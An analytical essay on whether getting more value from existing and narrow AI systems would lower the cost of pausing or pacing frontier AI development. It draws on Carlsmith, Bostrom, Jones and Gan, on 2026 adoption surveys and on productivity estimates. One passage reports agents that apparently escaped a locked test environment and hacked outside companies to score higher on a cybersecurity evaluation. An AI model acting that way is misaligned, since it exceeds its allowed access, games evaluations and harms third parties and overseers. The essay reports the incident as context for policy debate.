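# Lowering the cost of AI restraint by getting more value from existing and narrow systems

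## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Capability restraint is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for steering or slowing the development of AI when safety requires it. It applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, whether or not they have been released. A company that holds back its next model gives up the revenue that model would have earned. A government that makes its companies hold back gives up some growth and perhaps some military advantage, and people who are ill may wait longer for a treatment. For any of these actors, the cost of restraint is the value they would get if frontier development continued, minus the value they get under restraint.

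One proposal for shrinking that difference is to get more out of sub-frontier AI, meaning AI that needs no advance at the frontier. This includes the general models that companies already sell, even the best of them, because using them more requires no new breakthrough. It also includes cheaper models that trail the leaders, and narrow systems built for one domain, such as protein structure or weather. A hospital that got most of what it wanted from these would lose less by waiting for the next frontier model.

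AI itself would do much of the work needed to get more value from existing and narrow systems. This AI labor, which people would otherwise have to do, includes tasks such as rewriting a hospital's old record software so that a model can read from it. It requires computing power. Developers use their chips for training, which produces a new model, and for inference, which means running a finished model to serve users. A company that trained less could use more of its chips for inference.

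### From the "AI summer" to the harvest

The idea first reached a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on March 22, 2023. The signers, eventually more than 31,000, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. They wanted other AI work to continue, with labs making existing systems more accurate, safer and easier to interpret. In the closing paragraph, they described an "AI summer" in which "we reap the rewards" of what developers had already built while society adapts. The signers wrote little else on the subject, and did not estimate how large the rewards were or how long it would take to collect them.

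Cleo Nardo, a writer on the forum LessWrong, took up the phrase within weeks. In *AI Summer Harvest* (2023), Nardo credited it to a forum user called gwillen, who had made the remark offhand in a private chat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, had quoted it online six days before the letter appeared. Nardo added "harvest" because "AI summer" already meant a period of fast AI development, and because farming illustrates the economic point. A farmer gains nothing by sowing faster than he can harvest. On Nardo's view, a lab likewise gains nothing by scaling up models faster than the economy can turn them into products, so slowing down would cost very little.

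This argument rested on the claim that economies adjust slowly. Prices are slow to change, employees have contracts, students spend years on a degree, and governments change at elections. Nardo guessed, as a rough intuition, that the economy needed five to ten years to absorb GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI followed it with GPT-4 about three months later. If Nardo was right, OpenAI could have waited until around 2030 without leaving the public worse off.

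In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023), Nardo also proposed a limit on the growth of training runs, modelled on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement. Training runs would grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the computation in the largest runs could grow by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58, each year, doubling every 18 months. On this schedule GPT-4 would have arrived in March 2029.

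Readers pushed back, and one of their objections seems to me-too strong to wave away: slow absorption does not make a better model worthless.

The gains from GPT-4 would come over the same years as the gains from GPT-3.5, but they would be larger. Firms also don't adopt every model in order. A company that adopts language models late starts with the best one on sale and avoids the expense of building procedures around a weaker one. A commenter under *AI Summer Harvest* worried instead that a freeze would let chips pile up until hundreds or thousands of actors could train powerful systems. Nardo replied that a cap on growth allows a slow increase and so avoids a freeze.

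Nardo's case is also in tension with the proposal to use AI labor. Nardo assumed that adjustment to existing AI would be slow, and little would be lost through restraint because of that slowness. Using AI labor to speed up the adjustment brings the benefits forward, but it also means the adjustment ends sooner, and developers then have a strong reason to build new systems.

### Carlsmith on what restraint is for

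Carlsmith came at the matter from the other end, by asking what a civilization needs in order to build very capable AI without losing control of it. In the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, from March 2025, Carlsmith pictures each developer as having a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" determine whether that happens:

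- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. It widens the safety range.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to hold development back, or steer it elsewhere, when a step would leave the safety range.

He illustrates this with an expedition into a dark cave, parts of which are coated in slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress stands for the heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation for the flashlight, and restraint for the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

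In the essay that followed, *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argued for directing AI labor at all three factors and listed four ways it could aid restraint. It could promote individual caution by giving developers better forecasts and advice about what will happen if they go ahead. It could help with coordination, for instance by negotiating or by designing commitments that each side can verify. It could support enforcement through monitoring mechanisms built into chips, inspections that protect privacy, or cyber techniques for shutting down a dangerous project. It could also shape broader attitudes and incentives, for example by helping to communicate the risks.

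Lowering the cost of restraint extends that last item, attitudes and incentives, though Carlsmith does not develop the idea. The extension is natural because what an actor gives up by waiting is an incentive, but his framework also contains a reason for doubt. Wider use of AI across the economy would ordinarily count toward what he calls backdrop capacity, a society's general level of abundance, health and competence. He doubts that safety-focused efforts should concentrate on backdrop capacity, because its effect on the risk is so diffuse. Making hospitals and tax offices run better counts toward restraint rather than backdrop capacity only if it changes the decisions of the people who set the pace of AI development.

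Carlsmith comes closest to the idea in his tenth essay, of March 2026. He grants that restraint has downsides, and says in passing that the case for slowing is stronger if "less-than-superintelligent AI tools" reduce the other dangers people face in the meantime. He also thinks countries are less likely to adopt a regime of restraint that allows no benign applications. But he regards restraint as an especially political problem, and so harder to apply automated labor to than technical research.

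Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep The Future Human* that developers should build tools instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Narrow systems already outperform people at recognizing speech, playing games and making scientific predictions, and in Aguirre's view such tools can greatly speed up other useful technologies without artificial general intelligence. Carlsmith has doubts about narrow tools as well, and guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than Aguirre hopes.

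### The five premises

Assembled from these pieces, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Much of the value in existing models is unused.** The gap between what models can do and what people use them for is a capability overhang. Testing this premise means finding out how much value is left in existing models, and what holds it back.
2. **AI labor can release that value sooner.** Here the test is what AI labor can do about the obstacles, some of which are missing software and some of which are contracts, habits and law.
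3. **Releasing it replaces value that stronger models would have supplied.** Two questions bear on this: whether narrow systems can supply the benefits people want from stronger general models, and whether wider use raises or lowers the demand for frontier models.
4. **Those who decide on the pace respond to the lower cost.** For companies, the question is whether they race less when existing models earn more. For governments, it is whether the extra value eases the competition between states.
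5. **The work does not itself advance dangerous capability.** The tools and instructions that make a model useful in a hospital can also make it more capable in general, so it matters at what point AI labor spent on wider use becomes a capability gain.

Premises 3 and 4 also presuppose an answer to how one should count the cost of holding back, including whose cost it is.

If existing models have little unused value, or AI labor cannot release it, the effort is wasted, with few other consequences. Premise 3 is more dangerous to get wrong. If AI labor releases a great deal of value but none of it replaces what stronger models would have supplied, companies will have more revenue to spend on training and customers will want the next model more. The effort would then have sped up the development its backers wanted to slow.

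### Why the question is live in late 2026

For three years after the 2023 letter, calls to slow down came mostly from outside the leading companies, but that changed in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

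A week later, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. By one tally that Mowshowitz quotes, nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed within a day, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind lab.

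The signers wrote that intense competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not mention the benefits that society would forgo. This matters for premise 4 because, if they are right about the obstacle, making existing models more valuable helps only to the extent that it reduces that pressure, and a public content with today's models may not be enough.

Still, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that nearly everyone who signed wants better chatbots, doctors and science and wider diffusion of AI, but wants to avoid a sudden leap to superintelligence. Diffusion here means the spread of an existing technology through firms, public services and households. In his piece on the employees' statement, Mowshowitz also predicted that if labs moved resources into safety work and raw capability progress slowed a little, diffusion and sales would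 rise. The five premises put the causes in the opposite order, with diffusion coming first and making the slowdown easier. Both could be true, and a lab that expected the extra sales would find it cheaper to slow down.

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than the employees and called for a slowdown now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the OpenAI incident. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states as far as possible. The pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense to him because nobody could say "what would you do with the extra time". He thought researchers could learn little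 about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Under the harvest argument, the same time could also be used to get more value from existing and narrow systems.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf was warier and asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. Those profits could be a hint that companies find restraint easier when their existing models make money, but a leader also has an interest in everyone slowing down while it is ahead.

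In a follow-up on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He remains opposed to a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. Getting more value from existing models would weaken his point about benefits, at least for a while. It would not affect the other two points unless it also changed what rival states do.

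Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Existing and narrow systems would have to make up for far less during delays this short than during the multi-year restraint that Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world would choose.

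## How should the cost of holding back be counted?

How much existing models would have to make up for, over 60 days or over five years, depends on what each year of waiting takes away. With F for an actor's yearly value if frontier development continues, and R for its yearly value under restraint, the yearly cost is

C = F − R

Extra use of existing models lowers C only if it adds more to R than to F. When hospitals and firms get more out of the models they already have, R goes up, but F usually goes up as well, because people keep using existing models when development continues. For example, a hospital that connects a model to its records has that connection whether or not development continues.

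This can go either way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that F is 160 and R is 100, so C is 60. AI labor then extracts another 40 from existing models, raising R to 140.

| | F | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extraction | 160 | 100 | 60 |
| Newer models would have captured most of the gain anyway | 170 | 140 | 30 |
| New workflows make each new model more valuable | 220 | 140 | 80 |

Suppose the hospital pays for custom software so that today's model can read its old records, which next year's model could have read unaided. The hospital would have had most of that gain anyway, so F rises by only 10 and the cost of restraint halves. Now suppose the hospital reorganizes its wards around AI, so that it can use each better model immediately and get more from it than it could have before. F rises by 60, and the cost of restraint is now 80, even though the hospital is better off than it was,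 with or without new models.

Economists call two goods substitutes when having more of one makes the other less valuable, as with butter and margarine, and complements when it makes the other more valuable, as with cars and petrol. The custom software is a substitute for a stronger model, and the reorganized ward is a complement to one. In the example, the dividing line between the two effects is a rise of 40 in F, which would leave the cost unchanged. A project can also change from a substitute to a complement over time, since software that saves a hospital from needing a better model this year may let it use one next year. Productivity estimates can help show how big the 40 could be in practice, and usage data provide evidence about which of the two effects is stronger.

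### Whose cost?

F and R must also be measured for a particular party, because society, companies and states can lose very different amounts from the same delay. If one lab holds back alone for six months, its customers can move to a competitor that kept going. The lab might lose most of its business while society loses almost nothing, because the competitor supplies the better model. If all the labs hold back together, none of them loses customers to a rival's newer model, but the public loses the full difference in value between the better model and the systems still available.

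The strategic cost of waiting seems to stay low while a state leads, but it could rise sharply once the lead is gone. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan cites figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that put the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore treats rivalry as a deadline and doesn't assign it a cost. Better-run hospitals would do nothing directly to restore a lost lead.

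### How long the cost lasts

The cost of restraint comes from delaying the benefits of advanced AI, not from losing them altogether. If restraint delays a cure for Alzheimer's disease by two years, the cure arrives two years late. With C at 60 a year, those two years cost 120, and the loss then stops.

The cost may last somewhat longer than the restraint itself, because developers may not catch up on the day it ends. If they resume at their old speed, everything arrives two years late, and the gap closes only when new models stop adding much value. If they resume with more chips and better methods, the gap closes sooner. The yearly difference counts until the gap closes.

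For people who die in the meantime, though, the loss is permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of the cost of delay focuses on these people.

### Bostrom's patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will if left untreated, and about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

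He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would defeat aging and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, while a failed one would kill everyone at once. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with risk x of failure gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 years whenever x is below about 97%. This cut-off depends heavily on the defeat of aging. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

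The choice is rarely now or never, so Bostrom adds time. Safety researchers lower the risk a little each year, and each year some people die who would have lived to see the benefits. Let p be the chance of catastrophe at launch, s the rate at which safety work shrinks it, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ the death rate afterwards (1/1,400). In the simplest version of the model, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as, roughly,

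s × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

On the left is the fall in catastrophe risk that the extra year buys. On the right is the chance of dying during that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small credit for the year of ordinary life lived while waiting. When the two sides are equal, it is time to launch. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

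| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The cuts in risk are relative, so a 10% cut lowers a 20% risk to 18%. Waits are long when safety progress is moderate and when the initial risk is high. Very fast progress leads to a short wait because the safety work is soon done, while very slow progress often leads to no wait because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

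The eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years if Bostrom assumes that people discount the future at 3% a year, and drops to zero if he also assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good. He thinks safety progress will be fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to matter, because they can then study that system directly. So he favors a "swift to harbor, slow to berth" approach, which means moving quickly to that point and pausing there for months or a few years.

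The reasoning holds, but some of the delays are short largely because the death rate is simplified. A rate of 2.5% a year gives an average of 40 remaining years, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people now alive will die much later, when they are old. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the population. With that rate in the inequality, and safety work cutting the risk by 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 6%, instead of 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best delay is then around a decade instead of eight months. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, which shortens this delay a bit.

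Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. He leaves future generations to later work and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The old and the sick can't wait long, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose, so he expects both groups to prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who read the paper as mostly favoring a rush, called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

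### Carlsmith's break-even

Carlsmith accepts the structure of Bostrom's argument, which compares how fast the risk from AI falls with the risk that something else may kill people while they wait. But he considers ignoring future people "a morally glaring omission", and he repeats the exercise for civilization as a whole. In that version, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from some other cause, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, replaces the death rate.

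Carlsmith uses the 0.75% death rate for individuals and a background risk of 0.1% a year for civilization, or about 10% over a century. He assumes, in favor of speed, that safe superintelligence would remove both dangers entirely. Even so, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

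His figures also weaken the case made by some advocates of restraint. If the total risk from AI is 1%, safety work can't lower it by 0.75 percentage points a year for even two years. Carlsmith criticizes people who call for restraint at risks that low, or who demand something close to a proof of safety before development resumes, without asking how much each further year of waiting would still reduce the risk.

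At the high end of his range, a year of delay must lower the risk by about three quarters of a percentage point to be worthwhile for people alive now. At the low end, a tenth of a point is enough for someone who cares mostly about the long-run future, because ordinary deaths, however terrible, do not end civilization.

### How existing AI moves the break-even

Carlsmith's remark about using lesser AI tools against other dangers can now be quantified. If existing models and narrow systems cut the yearly death rate from 0.75% to 0.6%, each year of delay would have to reduce AI risk by only 0.6 percentage points to be worth it for people now alive. If they halved the chance of a catastrophic pandemic or war, the reduction needed to make delay worth it for civilization would fall from 0.1 points to 0.05.

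Under Bostrom's inequality, a lower death rate can justify a much longer delay. Suppose the death rate is 2.5%, the figure Bostrom uses, the initial risk is 20%, and safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year. Reducing deaths by a tenth would then lengthen the best delay from eight months to about 18 months, and halving them would lengthen it to about six and a half years. The effect is this strong because 20% is close to the point where waiting stops being worthwhile. If the initial risk were 50%, reducing deaths by a tenth would add less than a year to a delay of more than nine years.

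Bostrom doubts that such gains would come quickly, because most people die of age-related and other medical causes, and new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then spread around the world. But he accepts that people would have reason to wait as soon as they could see the improvement coming. If they were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they would expect a 50-year delay to lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years does now.

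He thinks a sudden change in the death rate around that time would more likely be for the worse. Specialized AI could help people make new bioweapons or run swarms of autonomous drones, or it could help set off a major war. In the version of his model where capable systems already exist and safety progress comes mostly at the start, doubling the death rate cuts the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months at an initial risk of 20%. Carlsmith similarly worries that AI may spread dangerous biological abilities faster than defenses improve. He counts this as one argument for pausing earlier, if there is a pause at all.

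This complicates the proposal to use existing AI more widely, because some of the danger comes from existing AI. A program that put capable models into every laboratory could raise both R and the yearly risk of a pandemic. The choice of benefits to pursue also matters. Better medicine does the most to make waiting bearable for people alive now, while detecting pandemics early or making war less likely matters more for civilization's long-run prospects. Neither does much to offset a company's lost sales.

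### Growth against risk

Medicine is only part of what people hope for from AI, and the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk ordinary prosperity is worth. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, advanced AI lifts economic growth to g = 10% a year and brings a yearly extinction risk of δ. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 there and the average person consumes about $40,000. A yearly risk of 1% passes the test, because 6% is less than 10%. A risk of 2% fails it.

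As people get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, so v rises and eventually it is best to stop running the AI. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, then at a 1% yearly risk people should run the AI for 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the appeal fades faster, at a rate Jones considers just as standard, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. Tom Houlden (2024) extended the model to pauses and reported in a correction added in August 2025 that the original code had an error. In the repaired version, some pauses are worth taking.

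Jones's test also applies to existing models, though he was not writing about them. Getting more out of them makes people richer without taking a new risk, and richer people should accept less risk for further growth. Suppose it raised consumption by 40%, like R in the worked example. If the appeal of extra consumption fades at the faster rate, v would rise from 6 to 8.8, and the highest yearly risk worth taking for 10% growth would fall from about 1.7% to 1.1%.

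By the same reasoning, the bad case in the example, where C rose from 60 to 80, looks less bad. F was 60% higher than R before extraction and 57% higher afterwards. If these figures were a country's total consumption, and its people cared about proportional gains, the delay would be about as hard for them to bear as before. A company that counts in dollars would find it a third harder.

Jones makes an exception for longer life, which doesn't lose its appeal the way a bigger house does. If AI lowers death rates, even large extinction risks can become worth taking. A population that today's AI had made rich but not healthier might therefore still want to risk building the next model.

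His later paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* estimates how much society might reasonably pay. US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. A delay that cost less than this and removed most of the risk would look cheap for society, whatever its effect on company profits.

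### What does a year of pacing cost?

None of this gives a value for C. On September 1, 2026, Guthmann (2026) asked for one in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* and reported having seen no great analysis of the question. In Guthmann's scenario, frontier training is frozen at roughly the best models of the day, but people can still fine-tune them with, say, a hundredth of the original training compute each year. They can also improve harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), reorganize companies around AI, and run data centers more efficiently. Guthmann asks how much lower growth would be after one year, or after five.

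Gan's November paper gives a partial answer. It covers 18 months of development, from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. In it, a lab divides its growing computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Gan follows the AI Futures Project in putting the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development goes at full speed.

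In the strictest policy Gan evaluates, the lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late, with all its spare computing power still going to safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, but only 13% of the five-year total, because most of that total comes after service resumes. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is about a third less productive than the AI Futures Project's figures imply. If research is as productive as those figures imply, seven and a half months of safety work up front would meet the same monthly risk limit. Customers would then lose 52% of the value over two years and 4.1% over five, again with an 8% chance of catastrophe.

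Gan describes the inputs as judgments, not estimates, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they show how much the answer depends on the time horizon. A government that looks five years ahead would count a loss of 4%, while a company that has to repay its investors in two years would count a loss of half its service value.

In both policies, much of the early loss comes from taking computing power away from customers. A pause could instead give them more. Gan's lab gives customers 45% of its computing power when developing at full speed. If it moved all its research computing power to customers, Gan's formula implies that the value of its services would jump by about half at once, and full-speed development would take about 13 months to overtake that. Customers would be better off during a one-year pause but worse off later, because each improvement would arrive late. The safety research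 that the pause was meant to allow would also run at half its usual speed, because it would have lost its computing power to customers.

Gan's formula also leaves out most of what Guthmann listed. In the formula, the quality of service depends only on how capable the frontier model is, so a year of improving harnesses and reorganizing companies adds nothing to R or F. The formula therefore can't be used to distinguish improvements that substitute for a more capable model from those that complement it.

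## How much value is left in existing models, and what holds it back?

Better harnesses and reorganized companies add much to R only if people are still far from getting all they can out of existing models. By the official count, about three quarters of American businesses don't use AI, and many of the rest use it lightly. So existing models could well have a lot of unused value, although some businesses may not use AI because it has little to offer them.

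### Who uses AI, and how deeply?

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. It rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% eleven months later, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a set of charts by the data consultancy Kent Applied. The next results may be hard to compare with these because an executive order led the Bureau to start asking businesses in October whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", as Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

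Other sources give much higher figures, mostly because they count something else. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights businesses by their number of employees, which raises the figure because large firms use AI more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the business survey with one of individuals, who may use AI at work even if their employer hasn't adopted it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, adds payment records from the finance company Ramp and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which more than a third of respondents work for organizations with revenue above $1 billion. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives worldwide figures.

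| Population | What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses, early October 2026 | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses with 250 or more staff, October 2026 | The same, averaged over six surveys | 40.7% | Willison |
| US businesses weighted by employment, winter 2025–26 | Any business function | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
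| US individuals, November 2025 | Generative AI for work | 41% | Allen |
| Businesses in Ramp's records, September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | An executive reports active use | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| McKinsey's respondents, May–June 2026 | Their organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | nearly 90% | Benaich |
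| World population of working age, early 2026 | Selected AI websites and apps | 17.8% | Microsoft |

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of all businesses that pay for AI at more than half. That seems too high, because it matches the Ramp figure and Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm. The Census figure is a better guide to American businesses as a whole. Microsoft's measure errs in the other direction because it leaves out AI features inside other software, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) points out. It also varies by country, from 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates to 31.3% in the United States.

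Businesses have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. About 9% planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and roughly that many did by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and actual use in October was slightly above that range. The share of businesses using AI is now rising by about eight percentage points a year. At that pace every American business would use it in about nine years, though the last adopters usually take longer.

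However, using AI is only a weak sign of getting value from it. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a forty-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, 95.7% of answers in the Census Bureau's supplement for the winter of 2025–26 reported no change in employment, and about two thirds of the firms using AI did so mainly to help workers with existing tasks. Use is also concentrated in a few tasks. When Anthropic examined conversations with its model Claude for a January 2026 report, the ten most common work tasks, out of more than 3,000, accounted for 24% of the conversations.

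A few companies have gone much further. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around it. Anthropic is itself an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. The company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson, and individual employees got more done as they took up new AI tools. Some of that gain must come from the models improving over the same months, so older models could not have provided all of it.

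### What would ten years with the same models be worth?

Economists usually estimate this task by task. They ask how much faster AI makes each task, how much of a worker's time the task takes, and how much of the country's total wage bill goes to that occupation. Multiplying the three and adding up the results gives the gain for the whole economy:

G = Σ (wage share × time share × ln(T₀ / T₁))

T₀ is the time a task takes without AI, T₁ is the time it takes with AI, and the logarithm turns the speedup into a growth rate.

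*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, applied this method to real use. The researchers sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken the user with Claude. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. The researchers matched the conversations to a US government catalog of occupations and their tasks, and assumed no gain for any task that did not appear in the sample.

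Claude estimates that programmers, for example, spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Cutting the time this work takes by 80% makes it five times as fast, which contributes 0.23 × ln 5, or 0.37, to a programmer's productivity. The researchers weighted this by programmers' share of the wage bill and did the same for every other task and occupation. If the whole economy took ten years to adopt AI for these tasks, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. That would double its recent growth rate and leave output per hour about 20% higher after the decade than it would otherwise be.

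The researchers held the models fixed for all ten years. They considered this unrealistic as a forecast, but it suits the question of restraint because it separates the value of using existing models from the value of better ones. Their estimate also gives some scale to the invented numbers used earlier, where AI labor raised R from 100 to 140. Even this fairly optimistic estimate reaches only half that increase, and only after a decade. At this rate of diffusion, a one-year pause would bring a gain of 1.8%, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would bring 0.3% to 0.4%, much of which would have come anyway. To noticeably reduce what is lost by waiting, AI labor has to compress years of adoption into the length of the pause.

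The 1.8% figure is probably too high for the models of 2025. It relies on Claude's own estimates of how much time Claude saved. When the researchers tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks whose real duration was known, its estimates ranked the tasks nearly as well as the developers' own did (a correlation of 0.44, against 0.50). This shows only that Claude can roughly tell long tasks from short ones, and it tended to overestimate. Its estimates of time saved also left out the time people spent checking and fixing its work after the conversation ended. Randomized experiments, which do capture some of that time, have found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss. People probably also bring Claude the versions of a task that suit it best, but the formula applies the saving to every version.

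Reliability matters too. Anthropic later lowered its estimate to about one percentage point a year after accounting for tasks that Claude fails, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a post on a consultancy's blog.

The formula itself gives high estimates for large speedups. If AI cuts a programmer's coding time by 80%, it frees about 18% of their week. If every piece of code still needs the same meetings and reviews, the programmer can produce about 23% more. The formula gives 45% because it assumes that people can do much more of the tasks AI has sped up without needing to do more of the others. Applying the stricter assumption to the whole economy roughly halves Anthropic's figure, to about 0.9% a year.

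However, the estimate leaves out some large gains. It covers only chat conversations, so it omits most work by agents, and it excludes gains from reorganizing firms or speeding up science. A freeze on development today would also leave us with better models than those of November 2025.

### Lower estimates and the productivity record

Anthropic took its method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) was far smaller. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for less than a quarter of that within ten years, which left 4.6% of tasks. He put the saving on these tasks at 27% of labor costs, the average from two early experiments. He concluded that total factor productivity, which measures output per unit of labor and capital combined, would rise by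 at most 0.66% over the decade. Anthropic's equivalent figure is about 1.1% every year.

Applying the same formula to both sets of assumptions shows where they differ. The 11% below is the share of the wage bill that Anthropic's result implies if every affected task saves 80%.

| Assumptions | Share of work affected | Saving per task | Extra labor productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11% | 80% | 1.8% |
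| Anthropic, with tasks in fixed proportions | 11% | 80% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic's share of work, Acemoglu's saving | 11% | 27% | 0.35% |
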